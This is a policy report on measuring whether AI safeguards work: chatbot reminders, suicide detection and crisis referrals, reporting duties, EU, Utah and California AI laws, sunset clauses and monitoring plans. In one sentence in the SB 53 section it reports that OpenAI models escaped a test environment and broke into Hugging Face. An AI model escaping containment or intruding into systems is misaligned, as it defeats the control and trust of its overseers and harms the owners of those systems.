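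Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued against mandatory reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their paper. The researchers cite several studies in which people knew their chatbot companions weren't human and became strongly attached anyway. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* quotes a Replika user whose companion made them happy even though they knew "in the back of my head" that it was an app.

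Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think this knowledge may even strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone tends to make us feel closer to them. A reminder might therefore encourage the dependence it is meant to prevent. It might also make isolated people lonelier by reminding them that their main source of comfort isn't a person. In extreme cases, they fear, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They mention a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot, though we can't tell from one message what effect reminders have.

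Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper that reasons from studies of attachment, confiding and loneliness, and they didn't test a reminder. They don't want to abolish reminders, but call for research on when to send them and how to word them. The wording could matter a great deal. Campos-Castillo said in an interview with Higley (2026, *Ask the expert*) that New York's reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That statement would probably hurt more than a plain notice, but it isn't in the law that New York enacted.

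Their argument also has a gap. If users are always thinking about the fact that a chatbot isn't human, a reminder shouldn't make them any sadder or more willing to confide. It can do harm only if it draws their attention to something they know but aren't thinking about. In that case it could also do good, for example by prompting someone to stop chatting and go to bed. So the fact that users already know doesn't settle whether reminders help or hurt.

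Researchers who agree that users know they are talking to a machine disagree about when reminders should appear. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that people Data & Society interviewed weren't confused about what chatbots are, and doubts that notices telling them are the best way to prevent harm. But Oduro wants reminders about a chatbot's limitations and risks to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges, which is when Laestadius thinks a reminder could do the most damage. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) suggests that it may be better not to interrupt people who are getting meaningful support. Rules based on a timer trigger reminders regardless of what the user is talking about.

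### What happened when researchers tested a label

Two experiments in 2026 tested the basic reminder that a chatbot is not human. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw none. The banner had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood and cared for they felt, how sure they were of being in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. The estimated effect on feeling in the right was −0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.06), so a large effect is unlikely.

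In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. On a 100-point scale, people moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label probably made little difference because 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

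A third group, who also learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and had instructions to hide this, moved only 6.3 points. People may therefore respond better to a reminder that tells them something new, such as how the company profits when they keep talking. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect could fade as people get used to the message. In the other experiment, new information didn't help much. When Ibrahim and colleagues warned people that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, they trusted it slightly less but were about as convinced that they were right.

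These experiments are good evidence that a label does little in one short conversation with an adult. They are weaker evidence about companion chatbots, because the participants had just met the chatbot and neither team measured attachment or distress. The label did not change how cared for people felt, which is mildly reassuring, but a lonely person could react differently to a fiftieth reminder. A benefit for the few people who are confused also might not show up in the averages. If a companion chatbot had 10 million users and 1% thought it was human, 100,000 people would be mistaken. An opening notice might help them, and so might Washington's rule against chatbots claiming to be human.

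Operators could run a better test on adults without breaking any of these laws. New York requires reminders at least every three hours, so an operator there could randomly assign users to hourly or three-hourly reminders, or to different wordings. California doesn't require reminders for most adults, so an operator there could compare reminders with none. Over several months, researchers could measure loneliness, time with friends, hours spent chatting and distress just after each reminder.

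Such a trial should also record what people do when they stop chatting. Tappin describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger online. Watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts didn't reduce it. A reminder to take a break may therefore help teenagers who go to find a friend but not those who open another app.

### Finding the users who need help

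A chatbot can't refer a suicidal user to a crisis line unless it recognizes that the user is suicidal. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to recognize such users, and Washington requires "reasonable methods". The Oregon Legislature asks for "evidence-based methods" of detecting thoughts or intentions of suicide or self-harm. The laws don't define that phrase, and even on a strict reading it would require evidence only that the method detects suicidal users, not that detecting them helps them.

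California uses the phrase differently. Its law requires chatbot operators to use evidence-based methods for "measuring suicidal ideation". This rule appears in the section on annual reports, but the reports don't have to include any such measurements, so it is hard to tell what the rule adds.

Hanson knows of no highly accurate, widely validated method for detecting suicide risk at scale outside clinical settings (*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum). In pilot studies, language models responded well when users stated outright that they intended to harm themselves, but were inconsistent when users were less direct. When the writer of one test message mentioned wondering about death lately, the model treated it as a philosophical question and didn't mention crisis services.

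Operators can catch more indirect statements by making detection more sensitive, but they will then flag more people who are joking, venting or writing fiction. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations involve suicidal thoughts. A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 800 appropriate referrals and 9,990 needless ones. That many needless referrals may be acceptable if each is a line of text, though users who see it often might start to ignore it.

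A detector needs to be more accurate when the response to a flag is more drastic. Sending police to the home of every flagged user would be unacceptable. A Virginia bill that didn't pass would have required reasonable efforts to alert emergency services or law enforcement in some high-risk cases. Oregon's law requires "additional intervention" if a user remains in distress after a referral, but doesn't define the term.

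Detection also reduces privacy. An operator has to analyze intimate conversations and infer a user's mental state, but Washington and Connecticut have privacy laws that restrict the use of inferred health data. Developers also need realistic examples to train a good detector. Removing identifying details from clinical records makes patients harder to identify, but it can also remove the context needed to recognize an indirect statement. Hanson notes that if people who talk to chatbots about their mental health refuse to share their data, developers may have the least training data on the people it is most important to recognize.

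### Do referrals help?

A referral can help only if the user notices it, contacts the service, gets through and benefits from the conversation. Lines for Life, which campaigned for Oregon's law, describes the lack of crisis safeguards on companion platforms as a public health problem in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (Lines for Life). It has experience of such conversations through its service where young people can call, text or chat with trained teenagers. But the service hears only from people who get in touch, so that experience can't show how many others dismissed the referral.

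Nobody knows how many people contact a crisis service after a chatbot refers them, or whether they fare better than they would have otherwise. An abrupt referral could feel like rejection to someone who has just confided in a chatbot. According to Hanson, none of the laws sets a point at which the chatbot must end the conversation, so an operator can make the referral less abrupt by providing the crisis service's number and letting the user keep talking.

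### What operators have to report

Starting in July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. Oregon operators must publish their own referral counts, their protocols, and how they use clinical best practices when a user remains suicidal after a referral, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Washington operators must post their protocol and the number of referrals from the past year, according to PolicyRisk's *Washington HB 2225*. New York's 2025 law doesn't require any reports.

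The number of referrals measures activity, like the number of doctors who took a course on opioids. Suppose two operators each handle a million conversations, 1,000 of which involve suicidal thoughts. Operator A uses the detector described earlier, and operator B uses a much worse one.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal users referred | 800 | 300 |
| Suicidal users missed | 200 | 700 |
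| Other users referred | 9,990 | 10,490 |
| Total referrals reported | 10,790 | 10,790 |

A regulator who saw only the totals couldn't tell the operators apart, even though B misses more than three times as many people as A. If A's total doubled next year, the regulator also couldn't tell whether A's users were in more distress or whether it had more users or a more sensitive detector.

A July 2025 version of California's bill would have required more reporting than the final law. According to a California Legislature analysis, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide itself. The second figure would have come closer to measuring harm. That version also required regular independent audits, but *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (California Legislature, 2025) shows that the legislature had replaced them with self-reporting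 by September. The final law says the annual report may include "only" the listed information, so operators can't use it to disclose anything else, even voluntarily.

Better data on detection would be fairly easy to collect. Oduro recommends reporting false positives, false negatives and how long it takes to connect a user with human help. Clinicians would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations to find the false negatives. Operators could limit the intrusion by sampling only users who agree, though those users may not be typical.

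Measuring benefit would require following people after the referral. Crisis services could count how many people arrive through each chatbot's link, without recording names. Researchers could ask consenting users a few weeks later whether they got help, whether they still have suicidal thoughts and whether they have attempted suicide. They would also need a comparison group, which they could get without withholding help. For example, an operator could randomly show some users a phone number and others a button that opens a chat with a counselor. Suicide attempts are rare enough that several operators would probably have to pool their data.

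Baseline data from before a law takes effect would also help, as the dispute over the antidepressant warning showed. Operators in Idaho and Nebraska still have several months to collect it.

### Can children at risk wait for trials?

Supporters of these laws can reply that children may die while researchers run trials. This argument is convincing for crisis referrals. Suppose each of operator A's 9,990 needless referrals costs the user $1 in annoyance, and we value a life at $10 million. If we ignore the cost of running the detector, the referrals are worthwhile if each one given to a suicidal user has more than about a 1-in-800,000 chance of saving their life. Nobody has measured that chance, but it could easily be higher. A legislature can reasonably require referrals first and collect evidence afterwards.

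The reply is weaker for repeated reminders, because they don't respond to an emergency and might hurt the isolated users they are meant to protect. Testing them also needn't take long. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr collected all their data in six days. Oregon and Washington enacted their laws in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), about nine months before the rules took effect. Operators could have run a trial on adults in that time without delaying protection for anyone.

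Trials on children are harder to arrange because researchers need parents' consent and have to be especially careful about causing distress. Results from adults also may not apply to a ten-year-old, who may be more likely to believe that a chatbot is a person. That possibility is a good reason to tell children at the start that they are talking to a machine, but a much weaker reason to tell them again every hour. A state could have operators test repeated reminders on adults before requiring them for children.

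## Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and monitoring plans

A legislature can adopt a safety measure without waiting for a trial and find out afterwards whether it works, much as the FDA does when it gives a drug accelerated approval. This makes sense only if somebody evaluates the measure and can act on the result. Several legal tools are meant to ensure this, and an important difference between them is what happens to the measure if nobody acts.

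| Tool | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis before adoption | The agency proposing the rule | The rule doesn't take effect |
| Scheduled review | Whoever has to write the report, then the legislature | The rule continues |
| Sunset clause | The legislature, which must vote to renew | The rule ends |
| Experimental rule | The agency, which must choose a comparison group, collect data and decide | Usually the trial ends and the old rule returns |
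| Monitoring plan | Whoever promised to collect the data and respond to them | The measure continues, unless the plan says otherwise |

A cost-benefit analysis done before adoption is a forecast, and the agency may never compare it with what happened. The other tools can all use evidence of a measure's actual effects. An experimental rule applies to some people or companies but not others, so that researchers can compare them. Under a monitoring plan, whoever adopts a measure commits at the time to collect specified data on its effects and act on them. Legislatures can also combine tools, for example by scheduling a review shortly before a sunset date.

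### Adopt now or wait?

In this invented example, a proposed guardrail has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of net good a year and a 40% chance of doing 80 units of net harm a year. It would stay in place for ten years, and a six-month study will show whether it does good or harm.

Without the study, the guardrail is worth 28 a year on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80), or 280 over ten years. If officials withhold it during the study and then adopt it only if it is good, they have a 60% chance of 9.5 good years, for an expected value of 570. If they adopt it during the study and always remove it if it is bad, they may gain an extra half-year of protection but risk half a year of harm, for an expected value of 584 (600 − 16).

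| Policy | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt for good | 280 |
| Withhold during the study | 570 |
| Adopt during the study, always remove a bad guardrail | 584 |
| Adopt during the study, remove a bad guardrail half the time | 432 |

Adopting a guardrail during the study gains only 14 units over waiting for the result, even if officials are certain to remove a bad guardrail as soon as the study ends. A bad guardrail left in place after the study does another 760 units of harm. If *r* is the chance that officials remove a bad guardrail, adopting a guardrail during the study is worth 280 + 304*r*, which beats waiting only if *r* is above about 95%. Even if removal is certain, it has to come within about five months of the study's result for acting first to beat waiting. The FDA took about four years to withdraw Makena after a trial found no benefit. With that delay, acting first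 would be worth only 456, compared with 570 for waiting.

An emergency can reverse this. Suppose an attack is already under way, so a good guardrail would prevent 500 units of harm in its first six months instead of 50. Acting first is then better even if officials would remove a bad guardrail only 7% of the time.

The value of 570 for waiting assumes that somebody adopts a good guardrail as soon as the study ends. If that happens only half the time, waiting is worth 285. A sunset clause also depends on somebody acting after the study, because the guardrail expires unless the legislature renews it. If bad guardrails always expire and the legislature fails to renew a good one 10% of the time, the policy is worth 527. At 30% it is worth 413, less than a permanent guardrail that officials remove half the time if it turns out to be bad. If the legislature instead renews every guardrail automatically,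 the value falls to 280, the same as without a study.

Developers have a better case than legislatures for acting before net benefit has been shown, because a company can switch off a filter in a day, while most American state legislatures meet for only part of the year.

### Reviews under the EU's AI Act

The European Union, Utah and California have all written reviews, reports or expiry dates into their AI laws. None of these laws requires evidence that its own rules reduce harm.

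The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 112* page lists the reviews the act requires. Every year the Commission, the EU's executive, must consider whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. By August 2, 2028, it must report on the areas that the high-risk list covers, on transparency and on supervision, and a year later on the whole act. All the rules stay in force even if a review is late. In the 2028 reports, the Commission must pay particular attention to regulators' resources, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, none of which shows whether the rules have prevented harm. It must also evaluate the "impact and effectiveness" of codes of conduct, but those codes are voluntary.

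Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the European Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline for its first annual review of the AI Act's bans and high-risk use cases. The review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026), is dated May 20, 2026. Officials consulted EU governments, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that mostly draws on news stories about AI.

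This method can find harms that the rules fail to cover, but not harms that the rules cause. If a company drops a useful medical product because of the paperwork, no incident database will record it. The criteria for changing the high-risk list also favor keeping rules. To remove a use from the list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. A rule that gave people a little protection at an enormous cost would therefore stay in place.

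The Commission acknowledged "a lack of practical experience" with the bans and said it could evaluate them better after they had applied for at least a year. It did ask one question about outcomes, after a member state suggested treating self-help therapy chatbots as high-risk. The Commission wanted to see first how well existing duties, such as telling users they are talking to an AI, deal with the risks in practice, but it didn't explain how it would measure that.

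The review identified one clear gap in the act, the lack of a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments signed on July 8, added one, which took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). But lawmakers were pushing for a ban before the review came out, so it isn't clear how much difference the review made.

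The Omnibus postponed many of the rules that the reviews are supposed to cover, but left the review duties unchanged. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reports due in August 2028 will therefore draw on at most eight months of experience with the first group and none with the second. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

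The Omnibus also relaxed a duty, in force since February 2025, for companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's learning. In explaining the change, lawmakers cited the burden on companies, especially small ones, but gave no evidence on whether the duty had prevented any harm, which they would need to judge its net benefit.

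Makers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale and write a plan for doing so. Under the original act, the Commission would have issued a binding template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. Companies get more flexibility, but regulators may struggle to compare the results if each company chooses its own measures. The monitoring tracks how the AI systems perform, so it won't show whether the act's requirements help.

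Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's power to change the high-risk list lasts for five years from August 2024. This works somewhat like a sunset clause in reverse, because the power renews by default for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first term ends.

### Utah's repeal date

Utah gave its AI law an expiry date. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149*, passed in 2024, created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory" to study AI, and required people in regulated occupations to disclose when a client is interacting with AI. The law would have expired in May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utahs 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) lists only one change, which moves the date to July 1, 2027. That bill went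 from proposal to enactment in 29 days, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025).

The Utah Legislature extended the law and, in a second bill the same session, set new disclosure rules for AI in consumer transactions and regulated services. So lawmakers reconsidered the substance of the law, but they didn't make the extension depend on evidence that the law had done any good.

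The learning laboratory could supply such evidence. CounselStack's *Utah Statutes* lists evaluating the "effectiveness and viability" of current and proposed AI regulation among the laboratory's purposes. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a study of whether regulation works, though the legislature can renew the law without waiting for the results.

The expiry date also applies to an odd selection of rules. The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists Chapter 72, which contains the laboratory, but not Chapter 72a. The Future of Privacy Forum overview shows that Chapter 72a contains Utah's rules on mental health chatbots. If lawmakers do nothing in their 2027 session, Utah could lose the body that is supposed to evaluate AI rules but keep some of the rules.

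### California's annual reports

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026 and has no expiry date. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

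California's own reporting duties start by January 1, 2027, and include annual anonymized reports on incidents and summaries of whistleblowers' reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update three definitions, including that of a frontier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that an earlier draft would have given the attorney general power over those definitions. Under the final law, only the legislature can change them.

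The bill requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so it doesn't specify what outcome evidence a developer must provide. The disclosures also cover only whether safeguards reduce catastrophic risks, so a developer doesn't have to say how many legitimate requests its safeguards refuse.

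The incident reports may not contain much evidence either. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, but SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Incidents that serious should be rare, so a year without any would be weak evidence that the law works.

### Do sunset clauses lead to evaluation?

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within five years. These laws put expiry dates on government agencies, so that legislators would have to decide whether each one was worth keeping. Richard Kearney, who surveyed the states' experience in *Sunset* (1990), found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of time and money and rarely ended an agency.

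Texas has had more success with sunset clauses, and has abolished or merged dozens of agencies. A permanent commission with its own staff usually reviews each agency every 12 years, before the legislature votes on whether to keep it. This suggests that an expiry date works better when somebody has the money and the duty to evaluate, since legislators can otherwise vote without learning how well the agency has worked.

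Congress attached expiry dates to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Critics can fairly call that a failure of sunset clauses, but the renewal law also required audits. In 2007 these revealed that the FBI had misused a different power, which let it demand records without a court order. Renewal gave legislators an occasion to ask for evidence, but they got it after making most of the expiring powers permanent.

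An expiry date can also come before the evidence is ready. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons was due to expire after ten years, and Congress ordered a study of its effects. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), Christopher Koper and colleagues thought it was still too early to judge, partly because the ban exempted the millions of large magazines that already existed. They expected any effect of a renewed ban on gun violence to be small, perhaps too small to measure. Congress let the ban expire that September. Supporters needed votes to renew it, so weak evidence counted against them. A permanent ban would probably have stayed in place despite the same evidence.

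### Objections to sunset clauses

One objection to sunset clauses is that every renewal invites more lobbying. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argues in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary tax breaks let lawmakers repeatedly collect campaign contributions from people who want the breaks renewed. Lobbyists should pay less for a two-year rule than for a permanent one, so total spending might not rise. But AI companies have lawyers and lobbyists ready for every vote, while the people a safeguard protects usually don't know they are the ones it protects.

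Firms may also hesitate to spend money complying with a rule that could soon disappear. A company that needs 18 months to build an audit system has little reason to start if the rule expires in two years. This is a real drawback of sunset clauses, but permanent laws can be unpredictable too. The EU's high-risk rules have no sunset clause, yet the EU signed a law postponing them less than four weeks before they were due to start.

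The most serious problem with sunset clauses is that people can lose protection without anyone deciding that they should. In 2017, Texas lawmakers finished their regular session without renewing the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor wanted votes on other bills, including one restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use, and the missing renewal helped him force a special session. The board survived, but a legislator could use the expiry of an AI safeguard as leverage in the same way.

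In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen defends sunset clauses because they let legislatures learn before committing themselves. His argument is most persuasive when a rule is burdensome, its benefits are doubtful and evidence will arrive soon. A light rule that guards against a catastrophe should instead stay in force by default, because an accidental lapse could do far more harm than keeping the rule a few years too long. A legislature could still require a public report and a vote by a set date, but leave the rule in force if the vote doesn't happen.

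### Rules with a comparison group

Sunset clauses and reviews set a time for a decision, but they don't create a comparison group, as an experimental rule does. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to know whether it still needed a restriction on short selling, which is a way of betting that a share's price will fall. It ranked the shares of about 3,000 large companies by trading volume and suspended the restriction for every third one. Researchers could then compare similar shares in the same market on the same day. They found little sign that the suspension did harm, and in 2007 the SEC removed the restriction for all shares.

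The financial crisis followed, and in 2010 the SEC brought back a milder version that applies only after a share's price has dropped sharply. The experiment had taken place in a calm market, so it was weak evidence of the rule's effects in a panic. An experiment with an AI filter could likewise fail to show how the filter would perform against a rare and determined attacker.

Some people will object that it is unfair to protect only one group. This objection is strong if the measure is known to work, but if nobody knows whether it does more good than harm, nobody knows which group is worse off. A regulator can also phase a rule in and choose at random which companies go first, so that every company has to comply eventually.

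### What a monitoring plan should contain

A usable monitoring plan specifies what data will be collected and what decision will follow from them. A promise to "monitor the impact" of a safeguard doesn't commit anyone to anything. The plan below is for a hypothetical fraud filter. Its developer assumes that an average fraud does $10,000 of harm and a false refusal costs $20, so the filter breaks even at 500 false refusals for each fraud it prevents.

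| Part of the plan | Fraud filter |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Money that victims lose, according to banks, whichever AI tool the fraudster used |
| Baseline | The same losses in the six months before launch |
| Comparison | Regions, chosen at random, that get the filter six months later |
| False-refusal measure | Independent experts read 1,000 randomly chosen blocked requests each month |
| Date | A public report seven months after launch |
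| Evaluator | A university team that the regulator chooses, with access to the logs and the right to publish |
| Test a stricter setting | Fewer than 250 false refusals per fraud prevented |
| Narrow or replace the filter | 500 to 1,000 |
| Remove the filter | More than 1,000 |
| If no report appears | The filter switches off until one does |

The invented filter from earlier in the report made 9,999 false refusals. At 60% displacement it prevented 38 misuses, or one for every 263 false refusals, so it would stay as it is. At 95% displacement it would prevent only one for about every 2,100, and the developer would have to remove it. The measured outcome has to include fraud committed with other tools, because the developer's own logs would look equally good in both cases.

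Even a very low figure would justify only testing a stricter setting, not adopting it immediately. The figure is an average over everything the filter blocks, and the extra requests a stricter setting would block may be much less dangerous than those already blocked.

Before launch, the evaluator should work out the smallest effect the plan could detect. If the regions with the filter would normally have 10,000 frauds in six months, chance could easily move the count by 200, which would hide 38 prevented frauds. The evaluator might then need to pool data from several companies or find out what a sample of blocked fraudsters did next. Without this extra evidence, the result will be unclear at the review date, so the plan should also specify what happens in that case. The developer could narrow the filter if it burdens many people, or keep it for another year if it burdens users little and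 might prevent many deaths.

There will probably be no biological attacks to count, so the monitoring plan for a filter against biological weapons has to base its thresholds on indirect measures. The developer might promise to tighten the filter if expert testers get past it in under 40 hours, and to consider removing it if weaker models without a filter give attackers the same help.

An independent evaluator matters because the developer has reasons to prefer some results over others, as drug companies did when they reported on their own safety programs. Somebody also has to act on the findings, as the FDA did when it ended the clozapine program.

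Developers can already make such a plan binding in California. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer could include the monitoring plan for its biology filter, with the count of false refusals, in its framework. If it then skipped the evaluation or changed a threshold without disclosing it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty.
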